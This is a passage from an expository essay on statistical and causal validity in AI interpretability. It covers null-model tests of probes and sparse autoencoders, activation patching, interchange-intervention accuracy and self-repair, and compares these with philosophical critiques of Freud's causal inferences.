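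*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a null model, meaning a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In one example, researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a copy of BERT with random weights and still found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes this result. A harder problem is a result that is far above chance but no better than what the same method achieves on a random network.

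A null model serves much the same purpose as an untreated group, although the interpretability papers do not draw this parallel. An important difference is that a researcher can make any number of networks that have learned nothing, whereas an analyst cannot find a patient known to have no unconscious wishes.

An early use of null models was to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones and found that some maps still looked plausible, so those maps could not have been showing what the networks had learned. Some maps look convincing largely because they trace edges in the image, and a viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may assume the classifier recognised the bird.

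### What different null models rule out

Researchers can remove different things from a network, so they have to choose a null model that suits the claim. The table describes several kinds listed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and a variant from one of its experiments. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the network's first layer processes it.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a clearly better score rules out |
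|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | The architecture and the text alone produced the result |
| Random weights after the embeddings | The trained embeddings | The result was already available in the embeddings |
| One block reinitialised | What the rest of the network learned | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would have given the same result |
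| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The probe merely fitted accidental patterns in the labels |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by an earlier stage | The result was already present at that stage |

Rotation shows why the choice matters. Suppose a linear probe multiplies an activation *h* by weights *w* to get a score. If a researcher rotates the activation with a matrix *R*, a probe with weights *Rw* gives the same score, because

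(*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*.

An ordinary linear probe can do equally well before and after rotation, so rotation cannot serve as a null model for testing it. But rotation is a demanding test of claims about individual neurons, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of many. The BERT study that compared neurons with random directions ran essentially this test and found patterns about as often in both.

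### Calculating a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on *B* null models, including training a new probe for each, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (*B* + 1).

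The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the null models, each of the *B* + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score. With 20 null models that all score below the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them scores at least as high, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

Twenty runs are therefore just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, but only for a single test. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the threshold by 12, a standard correction, needs a *p* of about 0.0042 or less at some layer, which takes at least 239 null runs. Many null models take little compute to make. For example, rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the network.

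A small *p* shows that the trained network scores higher than the null models, but not that the proposed explanation is correct. In the two-pathway example, either one-node circuit would easily outperform a random circuit. The paper itself calls correcting dead salmons "a low bar".

### Probes on trained and random networks

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, using 100 null models in each. The first task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's average activation for each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from that of the same layer in randomly reinitialised networks.

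A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network identifies the reviewer's opinion. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers, and a larger study might detect a difference that this one missed.

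The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words themselves, since "table" is usually a noun, and remains after passing through random layers. The test measures what the trained layers add to that information.

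The third task repeated part of an earlier study of whether language models represent geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The measure was *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the later layers.

The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, so much of the geographical information was present before the first layer. After the random layers, *R*² fell to about 0.38. The trained network scored slightly higher than the random layers, and by the final layers its lead was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. The lead is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although it is small compared with what the embeddings provided.

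This null model also includes some learning, because the network acquired its embeddings during training. The experiment shows that the later layers add geographical information, but measuring how much the whole network learned about geography would also require a comparison with random embeddings.

### Labels for features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (transformers are the type of network behind most language models). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies. Some copies had every weight replaced, while others kept the trained embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training.

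For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then saw passages with certain words marked and judged from the label whether those words activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt activations were often similar too.

As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model random noise in place of each word's embedding, drawing new noise every time the word appeared. Label scores then fell almost to chance. So the scores do measure whether a feature responds consistently to recognisable patterns in the text. A random network can have such features because it turns the same word into similar activations each time. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

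A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, although the feature may still do so. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

They found one difference by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If *pₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

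*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*.

A feature active on a single token has entropy *H* = 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has *H* = log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the randomised models it tended to be lower, because features responded to one or a few tokens. But entropy alone cannot identify abstract features, because it was also high in the noise control, where the features were nearly impossible to label.

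The label scores of trained and random networks do not always overlap. Random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low, and an earlier study had found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because many of its concepts appear rarely and correspond closely to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

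### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They restricted either the encoder, which detects features, or the decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activation, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, while the encoder learns.
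- **Frozen encoder:** random weights fix the pattern each feature responds to, while the activation threshold and the decoder are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns freely, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual tests detect whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should score far higher than these. In the paper's main comparison, the trained SAE scored 0.90 for labels and the restricted version scored 0.87. The next table gives three other scores for one type of SAE, at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Probing tests how well the single most useful feature separates two classes of text, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output about which language people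 in Paris speak.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen version matches it on editing but not on probing, where the frozen decoder comes closest. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. So training usually helps, but often by so little that a good score alone is poor evidence of training.

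The soft-frozen version is also less random than it may seem. If *r* is a random starting direction and *f* is a real feature's direction at right angles to it, then 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *f*. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but this does not rule out partial alignment. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the largest possible similarity with *f* to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so their argument does not depend entirely on the looser limit.

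The label scores depend on when a feature is active, which the soft-frozen SAE can learn. Freezing the encoder prevents most of this learning, and only about 30% of features then scored above 0.7. The close scores of 0.87 and 0.90 therefore show that good labels do not require well-learned directions, but not that random activation patterns are just as easy to label.

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so the team also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features on average. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with the correct average number active at once. When some true features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the TopK type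 recovered 43%.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other types recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. SAEs can therefore find the right features under some conditions, but we can't tell when they have from how much variance they explain. TopK did not repeat this success on Gemma, where its partly random versions remained competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that a new type would have stronger support if it substantially outperformed the frozen versions.

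## What intervening on a network can show about causes

A network can beat every null model even if the feature a researcher found in it does nothing. Someone who labels a feature "legal language" usually believes that it helps the network process legal text, which is a claim about causes. The label alone gives no reason to believe this, because it only describes what the texts that activate the feature have in common. Freud and Breuer similarly concluded that a memory had caused a symptom when the two resembled each other.

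### Likeness and cause

In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum calls a similarity in content between two events a thematic affinity, and argues that it never shows by itself that one event caused the other. One of his examples is Breuer's patient Anna O., who watched in silent disgust as a dog lapped water from a companion's glass, and later became so averse to drinking water that she almost died of thirst. Both episodes involve aversion, but many other episodes in her life might have involved it too.

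Freud's case of the Rat Man has more steps. At the age of three or four the patient bit someone, probably his nurse, and his father beat him for it. As a soldier he heard of a punishment in which rats bore into a criminal's anus, and he became obsessed with the fear that this would happen to his father, who was already dead, and to the woman he later married. Freud inferred that the beating had left the patient with an unconscious hatred of his father, that this hatred made him wish the punishment on his father, and that he had turned the wish into a fear. Grünbaum is willing to grant the beating and the hatred. He disputes the step from the hatred to the rats, which depends on the likeness between a biting child and a biting animal.

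People sometimes correctly infer a cause from its likeness to an effect. A tourist who sees foot-shaped marks on a beach can conclude that someone walked there, but only because the tourist also knows that wind hardly ever makes such marks. Grünbaum imagines a woman who visits Frank Lloyd Wright's house Falling Water and that night dreams of a house just like it, down to fine details of the interior. She had never heard of the house before or dreamed of one like it, so the visit probably shaped the dream. He contrasts this with a dream of his own about some house or other. He sees houses every day, whether or not he dreams of one that night, so seeing houses the day before does not explain the dream.

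In his account, a condition *X* can be causally relevant to an outcome *Y* within a class of cases *C* only if it makes a difference to how often *Y* occurs:

P(*Y*|*X*, *C*) ≠ P(*Y*|not *X*, *C*).

A condition can be necessary and still fail this test. Everyone with paranoia breathes, but so does everyone without it, so breathing does not explain why some people are paranoid and others are not. Grünbaum adds that even a difference in frequency may not be causal, since something else could produce both *X* and *Y*. He also points out, against philosophers who thought Freud had confused meanings with causes, that two events can be linked by both theme and cause.

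A feature can also fit its label without having the effects the label suggests. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Some neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that use the concept. The interpretability papers do not compare this with Freud's reasoning, and the comparison fits only the step from activation to output. The text does help to cause the activation, because the network computes the activation from it, but the activation may not affect what the network does next.

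### Encoded, used, necessary and sufficient

Researchers who say that a part of a network "represents" a property may be making any of four claims. The part encodes the property if someone can read the property from the part's activation. The network uses the part if, in an ordinary run, the network's output depends on what the part encodes. The part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if giving it the right activation produces the behaviour with the rest of the input unchanged.

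These claims can be true separately. In the two-pathway example, the network uses both pathways, but either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Showing that a part is necessary can also be uninformative. Removing the embeddings would stop a language model from handling contracts, but it would also stop the model from handling anything else. An ablation should therefore always include a comparison with other tasks.

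A probe can support only the first claim, and the other three require an intervention.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What the researcher compares | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input | Output on the same input, with and without the change | The part is necessary, if this behaviour fails and others survive |
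| Activation patching | Copies an activation from a run on input A into a run on input B | Output on B, with and without the copy | The part is sufficient to move the answer towards A's |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of a direction to the activations | Output at different strengths | The direction is sufficient at that strength |
| Interchange intervention | Patches the part that supposedly holds one variable of an algorithm | The network's output and the algorithm's output after the same swap | The network uses the part as the algorithm uses the variable |

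The direction of a patch affects what it tests. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a researcher copies one part's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and the answer becomes "Paris", that part was enough to change the answer. If the researcher instead copies the part's Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and the model can no longer produce "Paris", the part was needed for that answer.

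Steering is the weakest evidence of use, because the researcher chooses the strength and can keep increasing it until something happens.

### How researchers calculate IIA

An interchange intervention starts from a proposed algorithm. GPT-2 Small can usually complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". One algorithm for this task first works out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and then outputs the other name. The result of the first step, *V*, is "second" for this sentence.

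The researcher uses this sentence as the base and a second sentence, in which the repeated name comes first, as the source. Setting *V* to the source's value makes the algorithm output the second name in the base sentence, "John". The researcher then copies the activation that supposedly holds *V* from the source run into the base run. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs "John".

For *N* pairs of base *bᵢ* and source *sᵢ*, interchange-intervention accuracy is

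IIA = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*ŷ*(*bᵢ*; *Z* ← *Z*(*sᵢ*)) = *f*(*bᵢ*; *V* ← *V*(*sᵢ*))].

Here *f* is the algorithm, *Z* is the part of the network aligned with *V*, *ŷ* is the network's top answer, the arrow means "replaced by", and **1**[…] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% means the algorithm faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions the researchers performed. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds under other interventions.

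What counts as a good score depends on how many of the swaps should change the answer. A network that ignores every swap but otherwise solves the task scores about 0% if every swap should change the answer, and 50% if only half should.

If a variable *V* is spread over many neurons, researchers can use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation *h* as a new list of numbers. They swap only the numbers assigned to *V* and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map by training it to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. Training the map gives researchers many more ways to find a match, some of which have little to do with how the network normally works.

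### When other parts take over

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is the change in the logit when all later layers keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when the later layers respond to the ablation.

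In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage can spread. At the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that contributes 10 points to the answer's logit therefore lowers that logit by only about 3 points. After an ablation, another attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

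Earlier researchers suspected that networks learn to repair themselves because of dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units during training. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favor the development of backups.

A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to compensate for the loss of its more important parts. In the two-pathway example, both pathways always operate, but some of the compensation in Chinchilla appears only after the ablation, so a researcher who watches the intact network won't see it.

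An ablation can also have no effect because a later part of the network normally erases what the ablated part contributes, so the contribution never reaches the output. In self-repair, the contribution normally does reach the output, and something else replaces it after the ablation. The two cases look the same if the researcher records only the final answer, but recording the later layers before and after the ablation can distinguish them.

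Erasure is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, while non-adjacent layers showed no such opposition. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

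To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, the team scaled the earlier layer's output from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of that output. When the team removed the output completely, the next layer often added to the missing direction instead, especially early in the network. The next layer almost entirely cancelled some directions and increased others by about half.

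An SAE may therefore find a feature at one layer that the next layer removes, so that later layers never receive it. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that these corrections explain why steering can require setting a feature to as much as ten times its normal maximum. They found that the correction begins to weaken once a layer's output has more than doubled, but they did not test the link to steering. If they are right, successful steering depends on overwhelming a mechanism that operates in ordinary runs, so the steered behaviour is a poor guide to what the feature does at its usual strength.

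### A pathway that only the patch uses

Ablation can miss a real cause. Patching along a learned direction has the opposite weakness, because it can produce the expected change through a route the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand.

The network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. Only *h*₃ passes *x* to the output. The value *h*₁ varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The value *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant.

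Patching from run A into run B along a direction *v* of length 1 gives

*h*′ = *h*_B + [(*h*_A − *h*_B)·*v*] *v*.

Suppose B has input 1 and A has input 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally splits the difference of 4 in *h*₁ between the two values, so the patched run has (3, 2, 1). Its output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching *h*₃ would have produced. But *h*₃ is still 1, and the change came through *h*₂, which is always 0 in an ordinary run.

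Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small with the sentences about Mary and John. An earlier study of the circuit for this task had found no significant contribution from the MLP at layer 8, but they still used DAS to search it for a direction that encodes the position of the names. At least 2,304 of this MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no connection to its output, so it could contain many directions like the misleading one above. They also used DAS on the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows what percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

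| What the researchers patched | Lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying one direction of the MLP activation removed almost half of the lead, but copying the entire activation, which contains that direction, slightly increased the lead. If the MLP normally carried the names' position along this direction, the full copy should have reduced the lead too. The single direction's effect also mostly disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect in the same test, removing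 127.5% of the lead.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". In their view, an explanation is good to the extent that it predicts and controls what the network does under intervention, and an unexpected route that does this is a fact about the network. But they do not defend the MLP direction as an explanation. GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they read the direction's IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything. Their own search in the residual stream at the same layer reached an IIA of about 70%.

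They also object to measuring the lead. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several parts often contribute to one answer, and three parts that each removed half of the lead would together reverse the answer. Both points are correct, which is a reason to report both how much the lead changes and how often the answer does.

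Wu and colleagues also argue that, in the small network, the test for illusions rejects even the direction of *h*₃, which obviously carries the signal. They split this direction into a part that cannot affect the output and a remainder, patch along the remainder, and get 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remainder shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. The remainder of the misleading direction, rescaled the same way, also gives 5, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

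The GPT-2 results are better evidence. The two teams agree that the residual stream carries the position of the names and that the MLP direction is a poor guide to it, but they disagree about what an explanation has to describe. A dormant pathway is good enough for controlling a model if it works reliably. Showing that the network uses the direction without intervention takes more than a successful patch, and comparing that patch with a patch of the whole component is an easy further check.

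### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS originally used linear alignment maps, which can rotate an activation but not bend it. The definition of an interchange intervention does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. They assume that:

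1. the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
2. different inputs give different activations at every layer;
3. at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it;
4. the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
5. the network solves the task.

The second assumption is probably the most surprising, but they prove that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

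Under the theorem's assumptions, each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. The map itself can identify the two inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

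They therefore also trained maps, including on networks that the theorem does not cover because they can't solve the task. For the task with two names, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, models of every size reached 100% IIA while their weights were still random. The team calculated these scores on prompts that were not used to train the map, so testing on new examples did not expose the problem. On a simpler task, judging whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, a small random network reached over 80%.

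A perfect IIA obtained with such a map is no evidence that a network runs the algorithm, since networks that have learned nothing get the same score. But one algorithm for the simpler task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small.

Using only linear maps restores much of the contrast. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Linear maps also gave different results for different layers of the small network, which suggested where it held each variable, but these differences disappeared with non-linear maps.

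But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways, which a linear map could miss. If researchers allow more complicated maps, they have no principled limit on how complicated the maps can be. Earlier researchers had the same problem with probes and never solved it. Reporting the simplest map that works is a partial remedy. For the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity required carries some information about what the network has learned. Requiring linear maps also doesn't make an explanation unique. The 159 perfect placements in the XOR network used its neurons directly, with no learned map.

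Freud's interpretations allow a similar freedom, although Sutter and colleagues do not discuss him. If the analyst may decide in each case that a table stands for a bed, he can adjust the correspondence between symptom and memory as needed. A fixed list of symbols would limit him as a restricted map limits the researcher, but it too would help only if patients' symptoms actually followed it.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

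Each of these results undermines an assumption that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* proposes that causal papers list such assumptions, and it sums up the usual mistake as "Validation is not identification." A patch that changes the output as predicted validates an explanation, but it identifies the cause only if the chosen parts include every causal route, patching does not activate a dormant route, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. Identifying a cause from a high IIA also assumes that training the map found a real correspondence and not an artefact.

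The proposal's rule comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect have to say what makes it identifiable. An interpretability paper would state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and which strategy supports it. A numbered section would give each assumption, the evidence for it, and either a test, an estimate of how much a violation would matter, or a finding that would count against it.

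*Position* reports an audit of ten papers to show that the rule is needed. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None directly tested an assumption, and three partly explored how their conclusions might change. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers and again found no such section, but they had only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen one in the main text. They also agreed only weakly about how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence therefore comes mainly from the first ten papers, which one person selected for the purpose and classified.

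*Position* answers three objections. Researchers who see interpretability as engineering can avoid the rule by not making causal claims. Those who think the rule is premature need not adopt any particular theory of causation. The third objection, that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, is harder to meet, and the paper proposes that reviewers look for real tests. Stating the assumption that "patching activates no dormant pathway" would have been easy but would not have revealed the problem in GPT-2's MLP, which researchers found by patching the whole MLP. Disclosure is most useful for assumptions that nobody would otherwise think to check, such as the linearity of an alignment map.

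### What an analyst could not try

Grünbaum's condition for causal relevance requires comparing cases with the suspected cause to cases without it. Anna O. had seen the dog, and no one could observe what would have happened to her if she hadn't. Even a randomised trial of psychotherapy has to compare different people, and it estimates an average effect. With a network, the researcher can intervene on one copy and leave another untouched. If the two runs are otherwise identical, any difference in the output must come from the intervention.

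Suppose Breuer could have deleted the memory of the dog from an exact copy of his patient. If the copy drank normally, the memory was one of the causes of the symptom. That would be much better evidence than the shared theme of aversion, but it would not show which aspect of the memory mattered, because the deletion would have removed her disgust, her silence and her feelings about the companion together. Breuer would need narrower deletions to separate them. If the copy still refused water, the memory might have been irrelevant, or some other disgust might have taken its place. To find out, he would have had to check what else had changed in the copy, as McGrath and colleagues did with the later layers of Chinchilla.

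## Predicting behaviour nobody has yet observed

A psychoanalyst can predict something about a patient that nobody has checked yet. Researchers can do the same with a network, and far more often. Such predictions are valuable because whoever makes them cannot have shaped the explanation to fit the result.

### Two senses of "novel"

A prediction is temporally novel if the investigator makes it before anyone knows the result. It is use-novel if the investigator did not use the result to build the explanation, even if other people already knew it.

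In a second 2026 paper titled *Position*, Stella Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how models develop during training, and they recall a temporally novel prediction by Charles Darwin. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 cm long, and concluded that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than forty years later. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit was only use-novel, because astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. General relativity gave the right figure without any quantity that Einstein could have adjusted to produce it.

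Temporal novelty is easier to verify than use novelty, since no one can fit an explanation to an unknown result. To verify use novelty, other people have to know what the investigator looked at and when, and often their only evidence is the investigator's memory.

Whether a hypothesis came before or after its evidence often indicates how much freedom the investigator had, even if the order is irrelevant in itself, as the economist John Maynard Keynes thought. Suppose a feature has no meaning, a researcher considers 20 labels for it, and each label has an independent 10% chance of fitting the texts in hand. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so finding a label that fits has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.88, or about 1.1. The chosen label has only a 10% chance of fitting a fresh set of texts. If a correct label would fit them 90% of the time, success on the fresh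 set has a likelihood ratio of 9.

A network's weights determine what it will do with any input, so "not yet observed" here means only that nobody has run it on that input. Lee and colleagues warn that machine-learning researchers use "prediction" for any model output. In science, a prediction is a statement of what should happen under specified conditions if an explanation is right.

### The Rat Man's punishment

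In his essay "Freud, Kepler, and the Clinical Evidence" (1974), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that a single case can test a theory, provided the theory implies a particular past event and someone can check independently whether it happened. He compared this with how astronomers tested Kepler's laws, by calculating the same quantity in two ways. According to one of those laws, *T*² = *a*³, where *T* is the number of years a planet takes to circle the sun and *a* is its average distance from the sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. Jupiter takes 11.86 years, so its distance should be 5.2. Astronomers can also calculate this distance by using the directions in which they see Jupiter from different points of the Earth's orbit. If they got 6, something in the theory would have to be wrong.

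When Freud treated the Rat Man, he still traced adult obsessional neurosis to sexual activity in early childhood. From this theory and the patient's symptoms, he inferred that before the age of six the boy had committed some sexual offence connected with masturbation, that his father had punished him for it, and that he had resented his father ever since. The patient then recalled a beating his mother had often described, and he asked her about it again. She confirmed the beating but said it was for biting someone, and she mentioned nothing sexual.

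Von Eckardt reports that Glymour concluded that the best evidence about the patient's life had refuted the hypothesis Freud then held. Freud was right about the beating, but predicting it carried little risk because many fathers beat their sons. He was wrong about the sexual offence, which was the risky part of the prediction.

The mother was a useful witness because she was outside the treatment. *The Case of the Rat Man* recounts that when Freud asked the patient why he laid such stress on his sexual life, he replied that this was what he knew about Freud's theories. If he had himself "remembered" a punishment for masturbation, suggestion would have been an obvious explanation. His mother's memory was fallible too, and a defender of Freud could say that she had left out an embarrassing detail. In Von Eckardt's summary, Cioffi accused Freud of habitually accepting outside evidence, such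 as patients' actual childhood histories, until it went against him, and then insisting that only material from analysis was reliable. To prevent that, investigators have to agree on the independent source before they consult it.

Evidence from outside the consulting room addresses the worry about suggestion, but not Grünbaum's other doubt, which is whether case studies can establish causes. Suppose the mother had described exactly the offence that Freud expected. His theory would have passed a risky test, but many boys with the same experience may have grown up without obsessions. Grünbaum similarly argues that even if a patient repeats a childhood conflict with the analyst, as the theory of transference holds, this does not show that the conflict made the patient ill. The absence of an event can therefore refute the claim that it is a necessary cause, but its presence is much weaker evidence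 for that claim.

In *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, Cartwright is more cautious still. She points out that even if investigators showed that such punishments can cause obsessions, something else might have caused this patient's.

Researchers can check a network's past more easily if its developers have kept the training data and copies saved during training. Cammarata's account of how the "do it yourself" neuron developed implies specific things about those earlier copies that anyone who has them can check.

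### What an explanation of a network can predict

The table lists five kinds of prediction, roughly in order of how hard they are to get right with a wrong explanation. The examples again use a feature labelled "legal language".

| Kind of prediction | Example | How a wrong explanation could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs of the same kind | The feature is active on more contracts from the collection used to write the label | The collection has a quirk, such as a standard heading, and the feature responds to that |
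| New texts written to match the feature's description | The feature is active on a lease that a language model has just written | The language model uses the same stock phrases as the original examples |
| Shifted inputs | The feature is active on a contract in French, or on a lawyer's advice in a chat | The shift leaves the real cue, such as numbered clauses, in place |
| A failure no one has seen | The model mistakes a short story that quotes a statute for a legal document | Anyone familiar with the model's behaviour would have expected the mistake |
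| The effect of a new intervention | Removing the feature harms the model's predictions on contracts but not on recipes | A rival explanation implies the same effect |

The order is only approximate. It takes little understanding to predict that an ablation will reduce performance somewhat, but predicting how a feature will behave in another language may take a good deal.

### Features that miss similar texts

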